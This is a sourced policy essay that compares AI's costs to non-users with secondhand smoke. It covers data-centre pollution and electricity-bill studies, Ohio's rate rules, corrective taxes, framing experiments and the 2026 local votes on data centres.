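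Data centres impose costs on other people through electricity bills and air pollution, and the pollution is the AI harm closest to secondhand smoke because other people breathe it. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first titled *The Unpaid Toll*, estimates what this pollution costs Americans. For each region of the grid, it assigns data centres a share of power-station emissions equal to their share of electricity use, then adds emissions from their backup diesel generators. It uses COBRA, an EPA screening model, to estimate how the pollutants spread across counties, how much illness and death they cause, and the dollar value of that harm.

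| Year | Electricity used, TWh | Deaths | Health cost | Cost per US household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 | $6.7 billion | $47 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 | $11.7 billion | $79 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 | $20.9 billion | $142 |

The health cost of data centres in 2023 was about 1.3 per cent of the health cost of all the fuel that Americans burn in power stations, factories and buildings. The model's estimates of the data centre cost for that year range from $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion.

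The calculation is similar to the one for smoke, but the risk is much smaller. On COBRA's low and high settings, an extra 0.1 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises the death rate by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent. In a county where 10,000 people die each year, that is 6 to 11 more deaths, far too few to notice in the county's records. The risk comes from long studies of air pollution in general, which is reasonable because a particle from a power station does the same damage whoever uses the electricity. However, the 433 deaths are an estimate, not an observed count. COBRA's emissions data also reflect the rules in force in May 2018. Assigning data centres an average share of the pollution could understate their effect where new demand keeps an old coal plant open, or overstate it where a company pays for new solar power.

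The people most affected often live far from any data centre. Some of the highest costs per household are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply electricity to neighbouring Virginia. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the largest concentration of data centres, but Han and colleagues calculate that fumes from the state's diesel generators cost each household there about $30 a year, compared with $47 in Montgomery County, Maryland. They assumed that the generators emit 10 per cent of what their permits allow, but in 2023 Virginia's generators emitted about 7 per cent.

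These figures cover every kind of computing, including banking, email and video streaming. If AI had used a fifth of data-centre electricity in 2023, its share of the health cost would have been about $1.3 billion. The projected increase of $5 billion to $14 billion by 2028 is a better guide to AI's effect because AI is driving much of the growth, though some of that growth would happen without it.

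### Gas turbines in Memphis

In Memphis, Tennessee, the pollution comes from the data centre's own site. xAI opened the centre in 2024 to train Grok and ran it partly on gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The nearest neighbourhood, Boxtown, is mostly Black and was already close to heavy industry. The company began running turbines without air permits, which it maintained temporary units did not need. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, counted as many as 35 turbines from the air. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15.

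Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to estimate that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, had risen by 79 per cent near the site since xAI arrived. The city tested for ten pollutants over two days in June 2025 and found none at dangerous levels, but it did not test for ozone, which forms from turbine exhaust in sunlight. The two findings are compatible, because a peak can rise steeply and stay below a legal limit, but neither shows the effect on anyone's health.

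Attribution is unusually easy here, since one company runs the site and uses it for AI, but the effect on residents has not been measured. Researchers could estimate it by comparing emergency visits for asthma in each neighbourhood on days when it was downwind of the turbines with visits on days when it was upwind, and then doing the same for the years before 2024. Wind direction does not depend on residents' income or smoking, so a difference that appeared only after the turbines started would be good evidence that they caused it.

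### Who pays for the electricity

A new data centre can raise or lower household electricity bills. For example, if a utility spends $600 million a year on wires and power stations and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), its fixed cost is 6 cents per kWh. Fuel adds 4 cents, so the price is 10 cents. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kWh, and the utility has to burn more expensive fuel, which raises its fuel cost to 4.5 cents per kWh. If the existing equipment can meet the extra demand, the fixed cost falls to 5 cents per kWh and the price to 9.5 cents. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year on equipment, the fixed cost rises to 7.5 cents and the price to 12 cents.

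Studies of data up to 2024 mostly describe the first case. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that household prices fell by 3.5 per cent each time a state's data-centre capacity doubled between 2015 and 2024, though the usual reading of its coefficient implies a fall of about 2.4 per cent. Companies may choose states where power is cheap, which would make data centres look as if they lowered prices. To avoid this bias, the researchers predicted each state's capacity from the length of its highways in a 1947 federal plan. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways, and today's electricity prices could not have influenced the plan.

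The method is clever but fragile. After the researchers adjusted for population and economic output, the states with the most planned highway were mostly large and thinly populated, and such states may have cheap power for other reasons, such as room for wind farms. A simpler comparison of each state with its own past found a fall about a tenth as large, and a comparison of year-to-year changes found none. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute that the power industry funds. The evidence that data centres lowered bills is therefore weak, but it does count against the claim that they had raised bills substantially by 2024.

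*Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University for the New Jersey State Policy Lab, compares household bills in 22,834 local areas across 24 states. Bills were $2.09 a month higher in areas with a data centre, on an average bill of $164. When Garimella compared areas whose bills had been similar beforehand, the gap shrank to $0.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He found no clear effect across whole utility territories, the level at which regulators set rates.

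Other researchers have found price increases. Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, estimate that ten more data centres in a utility's territory raise prices by 13 per cent, and that a single very large one raises them by 4 per cent. Households paid more of the increase than businesses did. Like Watten's team, they used the location of fibre-optic cable to predict where data centres would go, but they found the opposite effect. They focused on the AI building surge, when spare capacity was scarcer, and on utility territories, where a local increase is easier to see than in a state average. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy report, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small rise in rates after a county's first data centre. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't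 Blame the Data Centers* summarises a University of Southern California study in which a first data centre raised the local wholesale price by $2.30 per megawatt-hour. If the utility passed all of that on, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $2 more each month.

Garimella's data end in 2024, before the largest AI sites opened and before a sharp rise in one wholesale cost. PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states, pays power companies to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day to $269.92 for the year that began in June 2025. For a household responsible for 2 kilowatts of peak demand, the difference is about $14 a month. Data centres account for only part of the increase, because PJM gave several reasons for it, including higher demand, power-plant closures and changes to its rules.

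In *Processing Power*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled which power stations would have run each hour between 2021 and 2025 without data centres. They found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 per cent, and that the increase could reach 20 to 50 per cent by 2028. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, and they say data centres could either raise or lower the fixed part.

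*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of building all 371 data centres announced in Texas. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October, or about $20 a month for a home using 1,200 kWh. About two-thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines. Developers often announce projects that they never build, but a quarter of the announced load would still produce 60 per cent of the wholesale increase.

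| Study | Method | Period | Effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | Measured prices | 2015–2024 | Household prices down 3.5% per doubling |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | Measured bills | 2014–2024 | No clear effect |
| Scalera and colleagues | Measured prices | AI building boom | Prices up 13% for ten more sites |
| Kay and colleagues | Model | 2021–2025 | Wholesale prices up 2–6% |
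| Kay and colleagues | Model | To 2028 | Wholesale prices up 20–50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Model, Texas | 2030 | Household cost up 1.64 cents per kWh |

None of these studies separates AI from other computing. Together they suggest that data centres had little effect on the average American electricity bill before 2025, that they have probably raised some local bills since, and that larger increases are likely where demand grows faster than supply.

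Zhou and colleagues also found that the increase in Texas would fall from 1.64 cents to 0.92 cents if companies could build gas plants beside the data centres. Generating power on site spares households across the state part of the cost, but people who live nearby breathe the exhaust, as in Memphis.

### Ohio's minimum bill

In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered the power company AEP Ohio to protect its other customers from the cost of lines and substations that it builds for data centres that do not fully use them. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), new large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The law firm Vorys notes that the rule covers new loads above 25 megawatts and that the previous minimum was 65 per cent. Under the new rule, a company that contracts for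 200 megawatts and uses 80 pays for 170, instead of the previous 130.

The regulator chose between two rival settlements. Its notice (PUCO, 2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google as supporters of one, and AEP Ohio, the regulator's own staff, Walmart and the Consumers' Counsel as supporters of the one it adopted. The Consumers' Counsel, a public office that represents households, says the technology companies' version would have put more of the cost on residents. The Buckeye Institute objects in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the minimum bill, long contracts and steep exit fees may drive data centres to other states. Losing them would hurt Ohio if they would have used the power they asked for, but would save other customers money if they would not have.

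The minimum bill covers idle equipment but not the rise in market prices, which was the larger part of the increase in the Texas model. The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) describes a second order that goes a little further. When a data centre on AEP Ohio's default rate intends to use more power, the utility must buy that power separately and charge the data centre the whole cost. This keeps an expensive purchase off other customers' bills. But the power still comes from the same regional power stations, so the purchase can raise the price that everyone else pays at the next auction.

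### What a tax could charge for

An Ohio-style minimum bill recovers a utility's costs, while a corrective tax would charge for harm that no utility pays for. Faivre and Cen compare three ways to apply such a tax. A charge on the tokens that companies sell would miss the electricity that developers use to train language models. A charge on rented computing would miss companies that own their data centres. A charge on the electricity and water that data centres use would cover nearly everything, and utilities already meter both. But operators might pass the cost on to customers, and companies might move to places without the tax.

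Dividing Han's $6.7 billion by the electricity that data centres used in 2023 gives a rate of about 3.8 cents per kWh, on top of the roughly 8.6 cents they paid for the power. A flat rate of 3.8 cents would charge too much for a site that runs on hydroelectricity and too little for one that runs on coal. To tax AI alone, officials would also have to decide which servers do AI work. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether the electricity used to run a search engine counts as AI use when developers later train models on the search data.

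A charge on emissions from power stations and turbines would avoid both problems. It would be highest where the pollution did the most damage, and setting it would not require knowing what the computers were doing. It would also raise the price of polluting electricity for hospitals and households, but the pollution harms neighbours just as much whoever uses the electricity.

### Why polluted information is hard to price

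Economists have no standard unit for charging for machine-written text, as they do for electricity with the kilowatt-hour. An estimate based on the attributable fraction needs the share of people exposed, a relative risk and a count of some bad outcome. Researchers have a rough figure for the share exposed but no relative risk, because they have not agreed on which outcome to measure. It could be false beliefs, wasted time, bad decisions or a loss of trust in newspapers, and these may not rise and fall together.

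Wasted time looks like the easiest cost to count. If 100 million people each lose a minute a day to worthless AI-generated pages, and an hour of their time is worth $20, the cost is about $12 billion a year. If each loses ten seconds, it is $2 billion. No one has measured either figure, so the totals are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The calculation would also have to subtract the time people would have lost to worthless pages written by hand and the time that clear generated pages save their readers. Faivre and Cen add the cost of checking information before relying on it, which falls on many people in small amounts and is difficult to trace to any one company.

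Some of the other harms are easier to quantify. Researchers could measure the damage to training data by the extra computing a developer needs to reach the same prediction error, and the loss of public answers by the extra minutes a programmer spends on a new error message. Nobody has made either measurement at scale, so a tax would be premature. Editors swamped by spam could require a small deposit with each submission and return it if a person evidently wrote the text. This would put the cost on the sender without requiring an estimate of the national total.

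### Benefits to people who do not use AI

An estimate of what an activity costs others should also include how it benefits them. Manning did this for smoking by counting the pensions that smokers never collected, which changed the result. Secondhand smoke doesn't benefit the people who breathe it, so the rest of the smoking estimate is nearly all losses, but AI can benefit people who don't use it. A patient may recover because a researcher used AI to find a drug, and anyone whose phone runs curl benefited when an AI-assisted researcher reported faults in it to its maintainer. If Watten's team is right, data centres saved many households money up to 2024. Data centres also pay local taxes, which voters give up when they reject one.

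An estimate of the total cost to others should count only the benefits that go to non-users. The hour a programmer saves with a chatbot and the revenue of the company that sells it matter to a judgment about AI as a whole, but they cannot offset harm to non-users. Gains to one non-user also do not automatically compensate another. A lower bill in Dallas does not help a child with asthma in Boxtown, and no number of new medicines would make it acceptable to circulate a fake nude of a schoolgirl.

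The benefits also do not justify harm that a company could avoid at little expense. Han and colleagues simulated a technology company's 13 American data-centre locations, moving flexible computing work to the places and times where the electricity did the least damage to health. The estimated health cost fell by 26 per cent, from $393 million to $290 million a year, and the company's electricity bill fell by 2 per cent. The simulation allowed each site to use up to 50 per cent more power than it does now, which many sites could not do. Where the work can be moved, though, people downwind would breathe cleaner air, and the company's customers and those who benefit from their work would lose very little.

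## Surveys and framing experiments: does stressing harm to others change minds?

Epidemiologists and economists can investigate whether a harm falls on other people, but whether saying so wins support for a rule is a separate question. An estimate that data-centre pollution kills several hundred Americans a year could be accurate and still change nobody's vote, while a false claim about harm to others could change many. The best way to test a message's effect is to give similar groups of people different messages and compare what they then support. Tobacco campaigners came to regard the protection of bystanders as a winning strategy, but researchers have seldom tested it this way.

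### Harm to the smoker, to others and to children

*Efficacy of Motivational Interviewing and Brief Interventions on tobacco use* summarises the most direct comparison, a small trial in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 52 participants smoked on some days but not every day. Half received brief counselling about what smoking could do to their own health, and half about what it could do to their friends and family. At follow-up, 36.8 per cent of the group counselled about harm to others had stopped smoking, against 9.5 per cent of the other group. These percentages appear to represent 7 people out of 19 and 2 out of 21, so only nine people quit. If everyone who dropped out was still smoking, the figures fall to 27 and 8 per cent. The trial also tested whether smokers would quit, not whether the public would support a law.

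Studies of support for smoking rules are larger but less direct. *Smoke-Free Policies in Multiunit Housing* asked 452 nonsmokers and 300 smokers in apartment buildings to rate arguments for and against smoke-free rules. Participants found the arguments about individual rights and responsibilities the most persuasive on both sides. Even nonsmokers rated "People have the right to smoke in their own home" higher (5.8) than the argument that ventilation and designated areas could accommodate everyone (5.1). But people may call an argument persuasive because they already agree with it, so the ratings do not show that anyone's opinion changed.

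In a New Zealand survey, *What is behind smoker support for new smokefree areas?*, smokers who believed secondhand smoke caused asthma in children had about twice the odds of strongly supporting new smoke-free areas (odds ratio 2.17, confidence interval 1.45 to 3.25). The belief did not guarantee strong support, since 79 per cent of weak supporters also held it. The attitude may also have produced the belief, because smokers who dislike restrictions have a motive to doubt the science.

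The experiment in *Message framing to inform cancer prevention pricing interventions* avoids that problem by assigning messages at random. In 2019, 1,850 British and American adults each read one of 36 messages about raising the price of alcohol, tobacco or sugary products. Messages about children and about cancer risk affected some outcomes but not others. With about 50 people per message, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect for any one product. It also provides little evidence about harm to bystanders, because children deterred from buying cigarettes by high prices are potential smokers.

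### The Dutch Smoke-free Generation

A Dutch government that took office in 2010 let small bars allow smoking again and shut down most of the state's work on tobacco. In response, three charities, for cancer, heart disease and lung disease, founded an alliance in 2014 to rebuild support for tobacco control. Willemsen and Been (2022), in *Accelerating tobacco control at the national level with the Smoke-free Generation movement*, explain that the alliance knew the Dutch disliked paternalism and wanted a theme that even the liberal-conservative parties could accept. It therefore framed its national campaign around protecting children.

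From November 2015 the alliance ran television commercials in which young children said how much they disliked adults' smoking. It wanted children born from 2017 onwards never to start smoking. The share of adults who knew the phrase "Smoke-free Generation" rose from 33 per cent in 2016 to 73 per cent in 2021. In 2021, 73 per cent also said the idea appealed to them. The Dutch Cancer Society reasons in *Multimedia campaign aimed at increasing support among the Dutch population* (2018) that a government is more likely to act when public support is high.

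The government that took office in 2017 adopted the goal. By 2022 it had raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by €1, introduced plain packaging, banned most shop displays and smoking on school grounds, and closed indoor smoking rooms. *Public support for smoke-free private indoor and public outdoor areas* reports that the country rose from 14th to 4th on a European scale of tobacco control between 2019 and 2021.

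It is hard to say how much of this was due to the frame. In 2016 another antismoking group took the state to court for consulting tobacco companies on health policy, and the government stopped consulting them. The new state secretary for health, Paul Blokhuis, was personally committed to reducing smoking. Willemsen and Been credit the frame and both of these developments, and evidence from a single country cannot show how the laws would have fared without one of the three.

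According to Willemsen and Been, research has shown that emphasising the protection of children increases support for tobacco control. The study they cite, *Public support for tobacco control policies* by Kuijpers, Willemsen and Kunst, surveyed 1,631 Dutch adults but did not test messages. It examined whether people who favoured protecting children, including smokers and opponents of state intervention, also favoured tobacco control. People who already like strict rules will probably favour both, whatever a campaign emphasises.

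The child in the Dutch campaign is both a bystander who breathes her father's smoke in the car and a future customer who sees cigarettes on display in a supermarket. Plain packaging, the display ban and the tax increase all protect her as a future customer. Mill's rule never covered children, so a government can defend such laws without showing that anyone's smoke harms anyone else. The Dutch case is therefore better evidence that protecting children is popular than that the bystander argument is popular.

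*Outdoor smoking as a nuisance to non-smokers* (Bommelé, Hipple Walters and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a 2020 survey of Dutch adults, 40 per cent of nonsmokers said other people's smoke sometimes annoyed them on the street, 39 per cent on café terraces and 2 per cent in places where children play. Respondents could name at most three places, and many playgrounds were already smoke-free, which may partly explain the low figure for places where children play.

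### Messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. On average, messages about jobs ranked first, those about children were also near the top, and those about extinction ranked last. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the whole theme's score. With only three messages per theme, one poorly worded message can change the ranking.

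This method ranks messages against one another, so the top message could be very persuasive or only the least weak. Nobody read a neutral text for comparison, and the researchers did not measure support for any regulation. The two most effective themes are not clearly about bystanders. Losing a job to a cheaper competitor is a loss that Mill and Pigou would largely set aside, and when participants in related focus groups talked about children, they kept mentioning teenagers who had died by suicide and were themselves chatbot users. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives, which could help a message about a neighbour's electricity bill but not one about harm to strangers.

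Researchers at the University of Zurich showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised fears of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people choose between pairs of invented regulations whose features vary at random. One feature is the regulation's purpose, either protecting people from AI harms or promoting innovation. This design can measure how much the public values safety, but it doesn't separate protecting users from protecting bystanders, since "people" includes both.

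Campaigners have run less rigorous tests. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions continuously on a dial. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. *UK Compass*, which also used dial tests, found that the strongest of five policy messages named who was responsible and what should be done. Such a message is easier to write about smoke in an office than about web pages whose authors are unknown.

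None of these tests isolates the non-user frame, because none varies who suffers a harm while keeping the harm the same. A better experiment could randomly assign 6,300 adults to four groups. One group would read about a patient who took a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice. Another would read about a patient who took the same dose after reading a web page that she did not know a machine had written. The third would read about a child who asked the chatbot, and the fourth would read something unrelated. All participants would then say whether they supported making AI companies liable for dangerous medical advice. Groups of about 1,570 give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two. The researchers should also ask how much participants resented being told what to do, as the pricing experiment did, because a message can convince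 people of its argument and still make them resist the rule.

### Whom people think AI harms

Americans are more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society than on themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves.

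Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports a larger gap from an online study of 403 Americans in October 2025. Forty-three per cent were more concerned about society than about themselves, 2.4 per cent were more concerned about themselves, and the rest were equally concerned about both. Participants then read and rated descriptions of 16 possible problems. They were most worried about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which can affect people who never use a chatbot.

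These results suggest that some people may be receptive to arguments about harm to others, but "society" is vague. Respondents may be thinking of children who use chatbots, unemployment or deepfakes. People also often think the country is doing worse than they are personally, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI.

The results depend heavily on which problems the researchers list. Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes did not include misinformation or data centres. Clearer Thinking, which published the full report of the 403-person study, notes that the list of 16 also left out data centres' effects on local communities. Li and colleagues dropped the demand for resources from their survey of 960 Americans because it seldom shows up when one person uses a chatbot. Yet data centres became the AI issue that Americans voted on most directly in 2026.

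### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to both CNBC and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40. They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. They rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, seven of which were non-binding. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

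Some of the measures are clearly about burdens on neighbours. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees in exchange for certain tax incentives. Voters in these places were protecting land, power, water and public money from a business whose customers mostly live elsewhere, which is close to the argument nonsmokers made about smoke.

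The results do not prove that this argument won the votes. Most towns held no vote, and a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. Just over half of the 41 measures were in Ohio, so they were not independent tests of opinion across the country. Ballots also don't record voters' reasons, and some people may have disliked the noise, the look of the buildings, the companies or AI in general. After the 2025 elections, in which data centres were also an issue, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll showed whether they had influenced voters. A September 2025 poll found that 44 per cent of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby.

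The campaigns may also have been one-sided, which would make their forty victories weaker evidence of the argument's strength. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported on a city that banned data centres in June 2026 without any formal opposition. The developer had already withdrawn its proposal and declined to fight the measure. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, complained afterwards that residents had lost jobs, investment and tax revenue. The tobacco industry, by contrast, spent heavily against the early smoking measures in California and Florida.

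These votes also have very little effect on chatbot users. Residents of a town that bans a data centre can keep using ChatGPT, because the computing will happen somewhere else. Voters might feel differently about a rule that made chatbots slower or more expensive. Researchers could find out why people vote this way by surveying towns before the next round of measures. They could randomly assign residents to be told that a proposed data centre would add $10 a month to household bills, that it would run AI models, or only its size and location. If the warning about bills reduced support for the project much more than the mention of AI did, costs to neighbours would be the more likely motive.

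### When the user is also the bystander

AI differs from smoking most in the overlap between its users and bystanders. In the early 1970s roughly six in ten American adults did not smoke, and their share was growing. In February 2026, 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots. The share who used ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 per cent in a year, although Pew reworded the question. Six in ten read AI summaries in search results, so even many people who avoid chatbots use AI in some form.

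| Group of US adults | Use chatbots | Expect AI to harm society | Expect AI to harm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 40% | 31% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 30% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 28% |
| Aged 65 or older | 23% | 35% | 28% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 70% | 24% | 20% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 24% |

In figures from Gottfried and colleagues, the age group that uses chatbots most is also the most pessimistic, whereas Asian and upper-income adults use them a lot and are less pessimistic than average. Use and disapproval have also grown together. The polling firm SSRS describes a June 2026 Pew survey in which 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

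A distinct group of non-users could still form. About seven in ten adults who do not use chatbots, or roughly a third of all adults, say they are unlikely to start in the next year. But most do not seem to be abstaining in protest, as six in ten call lack of interest a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. The oldest adults use chatbots least, yet they are the least likely to expect AI to harm society and the most likely to be unsure. In the Dutch smoking survey, people who had never smoked were more often annoyed by smoke in the street (43 per cent) than former smokers were (34 per cent). Abstaining from smoking was linked to complaining about it, a pattern that does not yet hold for AI.

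The overlap doesn't weaken the moral argument, since a woman who uses a chatbot at work hasn't given anyone permission to fake nude pictures of her. Users can also support limits, as many smokers did in the 1970s. But the overlap makes it harder to build a movement around an identity like "nonsmoker". And because many bystanders also benefit from the technology, they may accept harms that people who don't benefit would resent.

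Some users may feel they have little choice. King's College London found that 48 per cent of the British public would rather avoid AI, while 43 per cent said they would use it in future. Reluctant users might support stronger rules for employers and companies, but they would be objecting to pressure to use AI, not to other people's use of it. The most likely counterparts to the antismoking groups of the 1970s are groups of people who share a specific injury, such as the neighbours of a gas turbine, the targets of deepfakes or volunteers who sort through machine-written bug reports. Members of these groups could use chatbots without contradicting themselves.

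### Cigarettes, slop and Andrew Ng's objection

Bloggers have already compared AI with tobacco. Go Make Things' *AI and cigarettes* responds to a suggestion that Firefox should include safer AI tools because hundreds of millions of people use AI anyway. The post likens this to offering "healthier cigarettes" and argues that vaping drew in people who would never have smoked. The comparison is about users, not bystanders, and the post recommends making AI look uncool. It also suggests that vaping may be worse than smoking, which contradicts mainstream medical opinion. But it reasonably challenges the idea that AI is inevitable by pointing out that people in the 1980s also found it hard to imagine restaurants without smoke.

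An essay on hidde.blog comes closer to the secondhand smoke argument. It coins the term "second-hand burdening" for AI use that saves one person time but takes up more of someone else's. In its main example, Bob spends two minutes generating product descriptions for a shop, and Alice, his manager, spends almost a full day finding the errors. The essay proposes that people say when they have used AI and check its output before passing it on. These rules would suit an office, where Alice knows whose text she is reading, but are harder to apply to a travel website full of invented attractions. The story of Bob and Alice is hypothetical, and it does not show how often people like Alice lose more time than people like Bob save.

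In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies, says he thinks opponents of AI pick their arguments for effect. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. He cites a large British study in which warnings of extinction largely failed, messages about warfare and the environment did better, and messages about job losses and harm to children motivated people to act. He recommends asking whether a critic's position is consistent or changes with whatever will sway the public.

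Ng is right about some campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues believe AI could cause human extinction, but they advise talking about jobs and children to build demand for laws that would reduce AI's risks in general. Bayer and Colgrove made a similar charge against antismoking activists, who talked about harm to bystanders partly to get smokers to quit. Industries test messages too, as the Tobacco Institute did when it hired Roper in 1978.

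A campaigner's reason for choosing an argument is not evidence that the argument is false. Antismoking groups stressed harm to bystanders partly because the argument worked, and secondhand smoke does cause lung cancer. Researchers can check claims about electricity bills or deepfakes without knowing why anyone made them. But campaigners who choose arguments by their appeal may neglect serious harms that test badly, and they have little incentive to look for flaws in a claim that tests well. The rule they want may also fail to address the harm they advertise. Strict licensing of the most powerful models, for example, would do little for a teenager who spends six hours a night talking to an older model. Legislators can ask whether a rule would still be worth having if the advertised harm were the only one it reduced.

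Ng's own claims need the same scrutiny. He writes that data centres are much less harmful to the environment than people think, because they are very efficient for the work they do. That efficiency does not help a family in Memphis that lives downwind of gas turbines, though studies of electricity prices up to 2024 do support his view that some fears go beyond the evidence. In his strongest example, nuclear power, he argues that oil companies spread exaggerated fears about its safety, and that the resulting reliance on other energy sources caused millions of early deaths from air pollution. If he is right, a campaign against a supposed public danger led to a much larger one, and the people who died had no more choice about the air they breathed than nonsmokers in a smoky office.
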